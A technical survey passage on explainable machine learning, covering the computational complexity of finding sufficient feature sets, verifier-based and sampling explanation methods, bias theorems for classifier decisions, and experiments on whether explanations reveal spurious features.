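Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check this quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

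For yes-or-no features that can take any combination of values, the results are:

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimal set | P | P | one coNP check per feature |
| Decide whether some set of at most k features is sufficient | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A decision tree is easy to check by following every branch that agrees with the fixed features and seeing whether they all end in the same class. A linear model can be checked by giving each free feature its worst value and computing the score. For a neural network, the check is in coNP because a single counterexample proves that a set isn't sufficient and can be verified quickly, but finding one is NP-hard. Finding a minimal set using these checks takes one check per feature.

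A minimum set is harder to find, even for a tree. Every branch that ends in another class must conflict with at least one fixed feature, and choosing the fewest features that achieve this is the hitting set problem. That problem is NP-complete, and a tree can represent any instance of it.

Linear models avoid this difficulty, as Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020. Suppose an applicant's score can fall by 5 before the lender refuses her, and changing her four features could lower it by at most 5, 3, 1 and 1. Releasing the features from smallest effect to largest frees the three with the smallest effects (1 + 1 + 3 = 5) and leaves one feature in the explanation. The deletion algorithm might release the feature with the largest effect first, which uses up the whole margin. It then has to keep the other three, so its explanation is minimal but three times as long as the shortest one.

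For a neural network, the question is whether there exists a small set of features such that fixing them keeps the prediction the same for all values of the other features. Problems with this "exists, for all" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. To solve one efficiently, an algorithm would need to guess correctly every time and have access to a device that instantly solves any NP problem. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) credits the hardness result to Barceló and colleagues and notes that an exact search may need exponentially many runs of the verifier, each of which solves an NP-hard problem.

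Allowing a few exceptions makes the exact problem harder, because one has to count the completions of the input that keep the prediction. For a decision tree with independent features, this only means adding up the probabilities of the branches. For a linear model, the count is already hard, and for a neural network the check belongs to PP, the class of problems that ask whether more than a given share of all candidates pass a quick test. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues proved that finding a small set with high precision is then complete for NP^PP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly with an instant solver for PP. This class contains all of Σ₂ᵖ. Anchors is practical only because it estimates the precision from a sample.

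The deletion algorithm also loses its guarantee when exceptions are allowed. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when two features agree, each feature is independently present in 2% of the drawn inputs, and the input has both. Fixing both features gives a precision of 1. Releasing only one lowers it to 0.02, so the algorithm keeps both. But releasing both gives a precision of 0.02² + 0.98², or about 0.96, which is above the usual threshold of 0.95, so the empty rule would have been enough.

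### What does a precision of 0.95 promise?

An anchor with a precision of 0.95 does not guarantee the prediction for any particular person who satisfies it, because the 5% of exceptions may be concentrated in one group. If applicants over 70 make up 5% of the copies, the lender could refuse all of them and the precision could still be 0.95. The share of exceptions among real applicants could also be quite different from the share among the copies.

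Sampling is also a poor way to show that there are no exceptions. Suppose 30 yes-or-no features are free, and exactly one of their 1.07 billion combinations changes the prediction. A 95% chance of finding it would require about 3.2 billion random copies. A verifier works with the classifier's formula, so it can sometimes find such a case quickly or prove that there isn't one.

The conflicting anchors that Siala and colleagues found with a logic solver are evidence of such exceptions. Any input that satisfies two anchors with opposite predictions is a counterexample to one of them, so for every dataset and model they tested, at least one anchor was not a sufficient set. This is consistent with the Anchors guarantee, which allows for exceptions, but a reader is likely to assume that a rule such as "if you live in P, you will be approved" has none.

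Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, measured how often sampling leads to insufficient sets, using their own procedure instead of Anchors. Their networks add up a separate contribution from each feature. They replaced each run of the verifier with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced values, and ran the verifier only on the finished explanations. It could prove only 31% of them sufficient on a credit dataset and 25% on HELOC, a dataset about home equity loans.

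Sampling took 5 and 7 seconds per explanation on the two datasets, while the version with a verifier took 133 and 318. But the sampled sets had fewer features on average than the smallest sets that the verifier could prove sufficient (2.7 against 3.8, and 3.0 against 5.6), so some were too small. Bassan and colleagues attribute the failures to peaks and dips in a feature's contribution that lie between the sampled values. Even in one dimension, a fine grid can miss these, and Anchors samples all the free features at once.

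One limitation of proofs is that a verifier may keep a feature in the explanation because of a combination of values that no real applicant has. Bassan and colleagues also mention that verifiers work with numerical tolerances and time limits, so a proof is slightly less absolute in practice than in theory.

### Faster proofs for small networks

Researchers at the Federal Institute of Ceará in Brazil have tried to speed up the original algorithm without changing its answers. They let each free feature vary over its full range, so their explanations avoid the weakness of a small ε.

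Queiroz and colleagues split the range of a feature into two halves. A set is sufficient over the whole range exactly when it is sufficient over both halves, and each half can be easier to check. For example, a neuron computes −x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Its value ranges from −0.3 to 0.8, so the solver has to consider both states of the ReLU. In the half where x₂ is at least 0.35, the value can't be negative, so the solver no longer needs the yes-or-no variable. Splitting three features produces eight pieces, and the number doubles with every further feature, so Queiroz and colleagues split only three, chosen at random.

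*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to avoid running the solver. When it releases a feature, it first passes the feature's range through the network with interval arithmetic, adding the lowest possible values to get a lower bound and the highest to get an upper bound. In the paper's example, the predicted class scores at least 1.1 and its rival at most 1.0, so the feature is unnecessary and the solver doesn't have to run. The intervals are often wider than the real ranges because the arithmetic ignores that different neurons depend on the same inputs. If the intervals overlap, the method runs the solver, using the intervals to remove many of the yes-or-no variables.

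The table gives the total time for a batch of explanations in some of the best and worst cases. The slicing results are for three split features.

| Method | Data (features) | Layers × neurons | Original (seconds) | New (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing | Heart disease (13) | 4 × 16 | 3,318 | 1,974 |
| Slicing | Australian (14) | 4 × 16 | 6,156 | 3,867 |
| Slicing | Hepatitis (19) | 4 × 16 | 463 | 626 |
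| Interval bounds | Digits (64) | 6 × 12 | 3,505 | 376 |
| Interval bounds | MNIST digits (784) | 6 × 8 | 9,171 | 2,513 |
| Interval bounds | MNIST digits (784) | 4 × 8 | 1,456 | 2,444 |

Slicing cut the time by up to 40% but was slower on every network with two hidden layers. Interval bounds cut it by up to 89% but were slower on 8 of the 14 networks, most of them small. Encouragingly, the largest gains came where the original method was slowest. Even so, the improved method took 2,513 seconds on a batch of 20 MNIST images, or about two minutes per image, for a network with only 8 neurons in each layer. The solver accounted for just 0.13 seconds of that total, so further savings would have to come from the bounds and the other preparation.

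### Releasing many pixels at once

Releasing pixels one by one takes hundreds of verifier runs per image. Testing each pixel separately and releasing all that pass would be faster, but it is not valid. For the lender's first applicant, each of the three features passes when tested on its own, but releasing all three would leave no fixed features to guarantee her approval.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, can release many pixels together because it also estimates their combined effect. It encloses the network's scores between linear functions, a technique called abstraction. It uses these functions to compute the predicted class's guaranteed margin over each rival class and the most that each pixel could reduce that margin. It can release any group of pixels whose combined effect doesn't exceed any of the margins. The reasoning is the same as for a linear model, except that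 each rival class has its own margin.

Suppose the predicted class leads two rival classes by 10 and 20. One pixel could reduce those leads by 2 and 8, and another could reduce both by 3. The first could remove up to 40% of a lead and the second up to 30%, so FAME releases the second first. Since the linear bounds are tighter when fewer pixels can change, FAME begins by assuming that only a limited number vary at once. After each round, it recalculates the bounds and looks for more pixels to release.

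The bounds are always conservative, so the explanation is sufficient within ε but may contain pixels that a more exact verifier could release. VeriX+, an existing method that uses an exact verifier, can be run after FAME. Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST and on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Each cell gives the average explanation size and computation time.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
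|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME on its own was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and its explanations were smaller on three. Smaller explanations were possible because VeriX+ guarantees only a minimal set, which depends on the order of deletion. On the fully connected traffic sign network, FAME's explanations were about 6% larger, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of consistent reductions in size.

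These networks are very small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Even so, the full procedure produces explanations containing between 114 and 224 of a digit's 784 pixels, and they guarantee the prediction only against changes of 0.05.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers that classifies small colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. The exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME released only about 6 pixels in a single round. Repeated rounds released 476 but took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The paper reports only 241 released pixels for the full pipeline and does not explain the drop. An explanation of that size keeps about three quarters of the photograph, even though the released pixels may change by no more than 2/255 of the brightness range. Some of the remaining pixels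 were probably kept only because the bounds are loose. The result shows that a proof is possible for such a network, but a person would learn little from the explanation.

### Networks that are easier to explain

A different solution is to choose a network whose structure makes the proof easier. A neural additive model, or NAM, has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

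score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Finding a minimum set then works almost as it does for a linear model. Bassan and colleagues rank the features by how far each could lower the score within the allowed distance of the input, so that they can release those with the smallest effects. They can't calculate these effects directly for a neural network, but the verifier can narrow each one down by repeatedly halving the range that must contain the lowest output. It can stop once the ranges for different features no longer overlap, because only their order matters. A second binary search finds how far down the ranking the explanation has to go. With 32 features, this search takes about five checks, whereas there are over four billion possible sets.

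They compared their method with the ordinary deletion algorithm, which went through the features either in the order the dataset lists them or in an order based on the model's sensitivity to each one.

| Data | Minimum set | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
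| HELOC | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

In practice, a minimal explanation can be much larger than a minimum one. On the breast cancer data, the deletion algorithm's explanations had four times as many features as necessary, although no single feature could be dropped on its own. On the credit data, deleting features in a good order gave explanations very close to the minimum size. The new method was the fastest on two datasets but the slowest on HELOC.

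However, because a NAM adds up a separate contribution from each feature, it cannot represent a lender who approves only people with exactly one of two features. Refaeli and colleagues therefore allow terms that depend on several features together, such as f(income, age). They prove that finding a minimum set becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even when each term involves only a small fixed number of features. In the worst case, these interactions make the problem as hard as it is for an unrestricted network.

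Refaeli and colleagues found two ways around this. One is to merge all terms that share features, directly or through other terms, when the interactions are sparse. The resulting groups have no features in common, so the method for NAMs can treat each group as a single feature, as long as the groups are small.

Otherwise, they require a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which a free feature may take a different value in each term. Suppose x₂ is free and appears in two terms. If it is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction does not change. Under the stronger requirement, x₂ could be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which gives −4, so the set of fixed features is rejected. This requirement never accepts an insufficient set, but meeting it can mean fixing more features than necessary.

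They tested both versions on nine tabular datasets with interactions between pairs of features and ε = 0.1. With sparse interactions, the method's explanations were smaller on average than those from either deletion order on all nine datasets. On HELOC they contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the deletion orders, and took 710 seconds instead of about 3,000. The method was also the fastest on seven datasets. With the stronger requirement, when all pairs of features could interact, its explanations were the smallest on only four datasets.

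The difficulty returns when terms combine more features. On bicycle rental data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with terms of up to four features. The method solved every case with pairs and triples, but Refaeli and colleagues found it substantially harder to reach an answer with four features per term.

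## When does a sufficient set show that a model relies on a feature?

A proof that a set is sufficient settles what a classifier does while those features keep their values. Someone auditing the classifier usually has a different question, which is whether it relies on a feature that it should ignore. Suppose the toy lender's postcode is a spurious feature: people in postcode P repaid their past loans unusually often, but the lender should judge each applicant's own finances. "The lender relies on the postcode" can then mean two things:

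- This decision depends on the postcode. The applicant would get the opposite answer if she moved and nothing else changed.
- The postcode alone can decide. Everyone with her postcode gets the same answer, whatever their finances.

Neither claim implies the other, and the lender has applicants for all four combinations.

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Does the decision depend on the address? | Does the address alone decide? |
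|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no default, in P | approved | {postcode}, {income, no default} | no | yes |
| Low income, no default, in P | approved | {postcode} | yes | yes |
| High income, no default, outside P | approved | {income, no default} | no | no |
| Low income, past default, outside P | refused | {low income, outside P}, {past default, outside P} | yes | no |

The applicant who has all three features would still get the loan wherever she lived, although her postcode alone would have been enough to get it. Moving to P would get the refused applicant a loan, but living outside P is not enough by itself for a refusal.

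### When can suspect features reverse a decision?

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or ethnicity, can reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when all its sufficient sets contain at least one protected feature.

1. Suppose some sufficient set contains no feature from G. Changing only features in G leaves every value in that set as it was, so the prediction stays the same and the decision is unbiased.
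2. Suppose the decision is unbiased, so no change within G reverses it. Fixing all the features outside G then guarantees the prediction. Those features therefore form a sufficient set that contains nothing from G.

This argument applies to any group of features G, whether or not they are protected. G can be the background of a photograph, a hospital's tag on an X-ray or any other group that an auditor suspects. If G contains only one feature, the theorem reduces to the rule that a feature is necessary exactly when fixing all the others does not guarantee the prediction. Because of the second step, an auditor doesn't have to list the sufficient sets and can instead fix everything outside G and check whether changes within G can alter the output.

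The theorem doesn't require the sufficient sets to share a feature, which matters when suspect features can substitute for one another. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades and failed the exam, but he is male and comes from a rich hometown. His minimal sufficient sets are {grades, male} and {grades, hometown}. He would still be admitted if only his sex or only his hometown changed, but not if both did. An auditor who tests suspect features one at a time would therefore clear the decision. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) makes the same point with the formula (x or y) and z.

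The first step of the proof needs exact sufficiency. When nearly all the drawn copies have postcode P, the empty rule counts as an anchor even for someone in P with a low income and a past default. The empty rule mentions no suspect feature, yet the lender would refuse her at any other address. Filling in missing features with fixed values can mislead in the same way if the value for postcode is P.

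Part of the theorem still holds for sampled rules. If every rule that reaches the precision threshold contains a feature from the suspect group G, then a rule that fixes every feature outside G must fall below the threshold, so some change within G reverses the prediction. But Anchors returns only one rule, not all of them. A more direct test is to draw new values for G while keeping everything else fixed.

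### What does one displayed set show?

Darwiche and Hirth also define a biased classifier as one that makes at least one biased decision, and prove that a classifier is biased exactly when some decision has a minimal sufficient set containing a protected feature. That decision may itself be unbiased. If the protected features are removed from such a set, the remaining features are no longer sufficient, so some input matches them but gets a different prediction. Changing that input's protected features to the values in the original set makes it match the whole set, so it then gets the original prediction. The two versions of the input differ only in protected features but get different predictions.

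For the applicant with all three features, dropping the postcode from {postcode} leaves the empty set, so the other input can be any refused applicant. That person would get a loan if they moved to P. Her explanation therefore proves that the lender relies on the postcode, even though her own approval doesn't depend on it.

This inference needs a minimal set, because a method that is only approximately minimal can display a suspect feature that the classifier ignores. Also, the proof guarantees only that a biased pair of inputs exists, and they may combine values that no real applicant has. With exact and minimal sets, a single explanation supports these conclusions:

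| The displayed set | This decision | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a suspect feature | may or may not depend on the suspect group | relies on the group for some input |
| Contains no suspect feature | does not depend on the group | may or may not rely on it for other inputs |

In another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, the same explanation fits a biased and an unbiased decision. This college admits three kinds of applicant: first-time applicants who passed the exam and have good grades or work experience, repeat applicants who passed and come from a rich hometown, and anyone from a rich hometown with both good grades and work experience. Robin and Scott both passed the exam and have good grades, work experience and a rich hometown, but Robin is a first-time applicant and Scott is a repeat applicant.

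Scott has four minimal sufficient sets, and all of them contain his hometown, so the college would reject him if he came from elsewhere. Robin has five, and two of them, {exam, first application, grades} and {exam, first application, work experience}, don't include the hometown, so Robin would be admitted from anywhere. But {exam, grades, hometown} is a minimal sufficient set for both. A reader who sees only this set can't tell whose admission depends on the hometown, and would overestimate its role in Robin's case. April has the same record as Robin but doesn't come from a rich hometown. Neither of her two minimal sufficient sets includes the hometown, so her explanations don't reveal the bias.

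### What would have to change instead?

The remedy that Darwiche and Hirth propose is the complete reason, a formula that joins all the minimal sufficient sets of a decision with OR. For classifiers in a suitable circuit form, an algorithm can build the formula in time proportional to the circuit's size without listing the sets. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) returns to the college example and writes such a reason as a list of conditions joined by AND. For Scott, the conditions are:

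- a rich hometown
- the exam or good grades
- the exam or work experience
- a repeat application, good grades or work experience.

Each line is also one of his minimal contrastive sets. Losing both the exam and the grades would get him rejected, because all four of his sufficient sets contain one or the other. In general, the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every sufficient set. The theorem about biased decisions follows: changing a suspect group of features can reverse a decision exactly when the group contains a contrastive set, which means that it includes at least one feature from every sufficient set.

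Because of this duality, each kind of explanation can omit features that the other must include. If changing one feature alone can change the decision, that feature is a contrastive set, so every sufficient set must contain it. If one feature alone guarantees the decision, it is a sufficient set, so every contrastive set must contain it. For the applicant with all three features, the sufficient set {income, no default} omits the postcode, but both of her minimal contrastive sets, {income, postcode} and {no default, postcode}, include it. For the refused applicant, both sufficient sets include the postcode, but she could also get a loan by changing her income and default record together, and that contrastive set omits the postcode. An auditor who can ask for only one explanation should therefore choose between the two kinds according to which kind of reliance matters.

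The duality also fails without exact sufficiency. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give an example using ResNet50, a photograph of a ladybug and a constant filling. A small set of pixels was enough for the class "ladybug", but revealing a few more (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the class to a young newt. Covering everything else in the photograph therefore changes the prediction, although the covered region shares no pixels with the sufficient set. They prove that a region whose covering changes the prediction must overlap with every sufficient set that holds under every filling considered, including partly revealed versions of the photograph. An overlap is also certain if revealing more of an image can never lose the class, but the ladybug example shows that image classifiers don't have this property.

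### How many sufficient sets does a photograph have?

The lender's applicants have one or two minimal sets each. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to count the minimal sets for photographs. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 square patches. They then looked for minimal groups of patches that, with the other patches blacked out, kept at least 90% of the class probability that VGGNet, a convolutional network, gave the whole image. They used a beam search guided by an attribution map to choose which groups to test. In one photograph of a goldfinch, they found three different regions that each produced a confident "goldfinch" classification.

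About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, which is a fifth of the area. Taking patches in the order given by Grad-CAM or I-GOS, two standard attribution maps, found such a set for only about half. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets per image when sets may not overlap, and 4.51 when any two may share one patch. These averages are too high to match their own breakdown. With no overlap allowed, 79% of images had only one set and about 18% had at least two. With one shared patch allowed, 59% had only one and about 31% had at least two.

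Even by these lower figures, a single explanation often leaves out an alternative. The real number of minimal sets is probably higher, because the search was incomplete and the count ignored sets that overlapped more. The results also apply only to black filling. With blur, small sets were enough for more of the images.

Shitole and colleagues draw a structured attention graph to display the alternatives. They start from up to three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible, remove one patch at a time from each, and record the classifier's confidence after every removal. A large drop shows that the patch mattered in that context. Sixty engineering students saw pairs of partly covered images and predicted which one the classifier would score higher for the original class. Those with a graph answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly, while those with a single I-GOS or Grad-CAM map answered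 5.4 and 5.3 correctly, respectively, hardly better than guessing.

Another group saw the sufficient sets without the graph of removals and scored significantly lower than those with the full display. This fits the difference between a set being sufficient and the model relying on it. The questions were about what happens when parts of the image are removed, and a list of sufficient sets doesn't show how much the confidence falls when a set loses one of its parts. The full graph took students longer to read than a map.

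### Asking for both properties at once

Instead of displaying several sets, one can look for a single set that is sufficient and whose removal also takes away the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* measures each property with a gap. The sufficiency gap is the difference between the model's output and its average output when it keeps only S. The necessity gap is the difference between its average output without S and its average output with no features known. For sets up to a chosen size, the method minimises

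α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the minimum is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap at most ε/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, each is at most 2ε.

The researchers applied this to a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, because one was enough for the prediction. In a patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set contained only the left side. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set might wrongly conclude that the network had missed the other haemorrhages. The sets they call necessary included at least part of every haemorrhage. On 20 scans, several popular attribution methods also found sufficient sets, but none found small sets that met the necessity condition.

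Removing a set that is "necessary" in this sense may not change the decision. In the patient with bleeding on both sides, removing the necessary set lowered the network's score to about 0.64, its score for an average scan. If the cutoff is 0.5, the network would still report a haemorrhage.

In a second experiment, a network judged whether celebrities were smiling, and a generative model filled in the removed parts of each face. The mouth was sufficient, but removing it did not change the prediction, because the generative model used the rest of the face to draw another smile. The necessary set also included the dimples and eyes, and when the whole set was removed, half of the new faces had no smile. This result depends on the filling method as well as the classifier, since a method that didn't restore the smile could have made the mouth alone look necessary.

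Kelly and Chockler use ReX's complete explanations, whose removal must change the predicted class. The new class can be informative. When they covered the complete explanation for a colobus monkey, which centred on its muzzle, the network answered "guenon". The covered pixels distinguished the colobus from a similar species, but the rest of the photograph was still enough for the network to classify the animal as a monkey.

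They also measured how much of an image it takes for the network to reach its original confidence. Across three networks and three datasets, sufficient sets found with ReX averaged about 4% of the image, while complete explanations, which also match the original confidence, averaged about 53%. In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set gave the right class with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.60 for the full image, and matching the original confidence took 82% of the pixels. So a set covering 4% of the image can give the right class while leaving out most of what affects the score. The 53% probably overstates how much of the image is needed, because their algorithm keeps adding pixels until the confidence matches to four decimal places, even when that means lowering it.

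### Planting a spurious feature

The toy lender's formula is public, so one can check whether an explanation reveals the postcode. Researchers can set up a similar check for a trained network by planting a spurious feature in its training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital's "MGH" tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the network would associate the feature with that class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

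They then verified that the network had learned the association. They added the planted feature to images that lacked it and that the network assigned to other classes, and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They labeled a network spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every planted feature. This score measures how often adding the feature is enough to change the prediction when the rest of the image is left in place. It doesn't show that any particular prediction on a tagged image depends on the tag, since a child's hand also contains real evidence of age.

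The experiment covered three kinds of explanation, and none of them searches for a sufficient set:

- four attribution methods based on gradients
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept that the user defines with examples
- influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

For the attribution methods, Adebayo and colleagues used a standard measure of visual similarity. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a spurious network highlights only the tag. The results for the hand X-rays were:

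| Method | Spurious network, tagged image: similarity to the ideal map | Normal network, tagged image: similarity to the same map | Spurious and normal networks compared, untagged image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it to a large extent when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag-only map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. The researchers classified their networks by adding the tag to other images and counting the changed predictions. This test gives much stronger evidence, but someone has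 to suspect the tag first.

Untagged images test the case in which nobody suspects anything. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail here too, although for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. That difference is of little use to an engineer who has no normal network for comparison, and it doesn't identify the tag, which isn't in the picture. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them as concepts, but testing for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal the spurious network. The blurred background was hard to detect with attribution maps or TCAV, even when the researchers knew about it.

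They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings for the spurious classifier.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
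| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the classifier. Without a warning, explanations still made people more cautious, lowering the median from 4 to 3. But with influence functions, the normal classifier also received a 3.

Other planted-feature studies vary in their conclusions. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues also found attribution ineffective for features that are hard to see, and Bastings and colleagues found that success on text depended on the task and the planted feature. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing explanations of any type when the spurious feature is unknown, and presents a more optimistic view of some explanations' ability to detect it.

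None of the methods in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues tests for sufficiency, so their results don't show how Anchors or a verifier would have done. The theory suggests that both would have trouble. On a tagged X-ray of a child's hand, the tag and the bones may each be sufficient, like the applicant's two grounds for approval, so a search that returns one set may return the bones and omit the tag. On an untagged X-ray of an older hand, adding the tag usually reverses the prediction. When it does, every exactly sufficient set must include part of the empty corner where the tag would go. In principle, this would reveal the problem to someone who had never seen the tag. But random or grey fillings almost never produce the letters "MGH", so a sampling method would leave the corner out. A verifier that allowed every possible pixel value would include the corner, but it would also include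 so much of the rest of the image that the corner would probably not stand out.

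## What have these methods shown about spurious features?

Adebayo and colleagues knew which feature to look for because they had planted the tag themselves. Other researchers have applied removal methods to ordinary models without suspecting any particular feature, and often found that the models make confident predictions from fragments of the input that mean nothing to people. Such a fragment may be a spurious feature, which predicts the label throughout the dataset, or a quirk of one network. The experiments differ in how well they distinguish the two.

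### One word of the question

The first examples came from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues kept one picture fixed and looked for an anchor among the words of the question. The model answered "banana" to "What is the mustache made of?", and the anchor was the word "What". When the question contained that word, the answer stayed "banana" about 95% of the time. The model gave the same answer when asked what the ground and the bed were made of. For "How many bananas are in the picture?", the answer was 2 and the anchor was "many". The model also answered 2 when asked how many people, zebras and planes there were.

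In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues found the same pattern with a different system and a photograph of a dog. The anchor was again "What", and the system still answered "dog" when the question became "What floor is featured in this picture?" or "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

The toenail question has no sensible answer, and a system that must answer can hardly do better than name the main thing in the photograph. The answer "banana" to the question about the ground is stronger evidence, because that question is clear. But "What" is not a sufficient set in the strict sense. For the same photograph of the dog, the system answered "white" to "What color is the wall?", so it also uses other words. "What" can still be an anchor because an anchor may fail on 5% of the drawn questions, and questions about colour were probably rare among them. These examples are also hand-picked, with no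 figure for how often one word is enough.

The 2018 paper also gives an anchor that includes race, an obviously suspect feature. For a model trained on the rearrest data, this anchor for "rearrested" requires the person to be male, black and unmarried, with one to five prior offences and a crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. The anchor makes this suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, since an anchor need not be exactly sufficient or minimal. One could quickly check by dropping the condition on race and measuring the precision again. If the precision fell, the model's output would have to depend on race for some of the sampled cases.

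### Deleting words until the answer would change

An anchor search starts with an empty rule and adds words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started with the whole question and removed words from it. Their method, input reduction, has three steps:

1. Estimate the importance of each word, meaning how far the model's confidence in its answer would fall without it. The gradient gives an estimate for every word at once.
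2. Delete the least important word.
3. Recalculate and repeat, stopping before the deletion that would change the answer.

To find the shortest possible version, they also used a beam search that tries several deletions at each step.

Feng and colleagues tested models on three datasets. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by marking a phrase in a paragraph. In SNLI, it classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers questions about pictures. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or picture unchanged.

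In one SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question is where the Broncos practised. The model answers "Stanford University" at every step below, and the two numbers are its confidence in the first and last words of that answer.

| Question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
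| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

"Broncos" is the first word removed, and without it nobody can tell which team the question is about. The deletion doesn't establish that the model ignores the team's name, because the model might choose Stanford University when the question names no team and still answer correctly about the Panthers. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test this directly.

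The shortest versions averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The model's confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues then gave the same tasks to crowd workers, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the original inputs and another saw the reduced ones. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

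| Task | People, original | People, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, implied | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradicted | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |

Workers also saw two shortened versions of each input, one from input reduction and one with randomly chosen words deleted. They preferred the input reduction version between 42% and 62% of the time, so it looked almost random to them.

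Feng and colleagues' SNLI results don't quite fit their claim that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label. People who guessed without using the hypothesis would average about 33% accuracy across the three labels, whichever label they favoured. The workers averaged 47%, so the one or two remaining words still gave them some information about the label.

### Is a leftover word a spurious feature?

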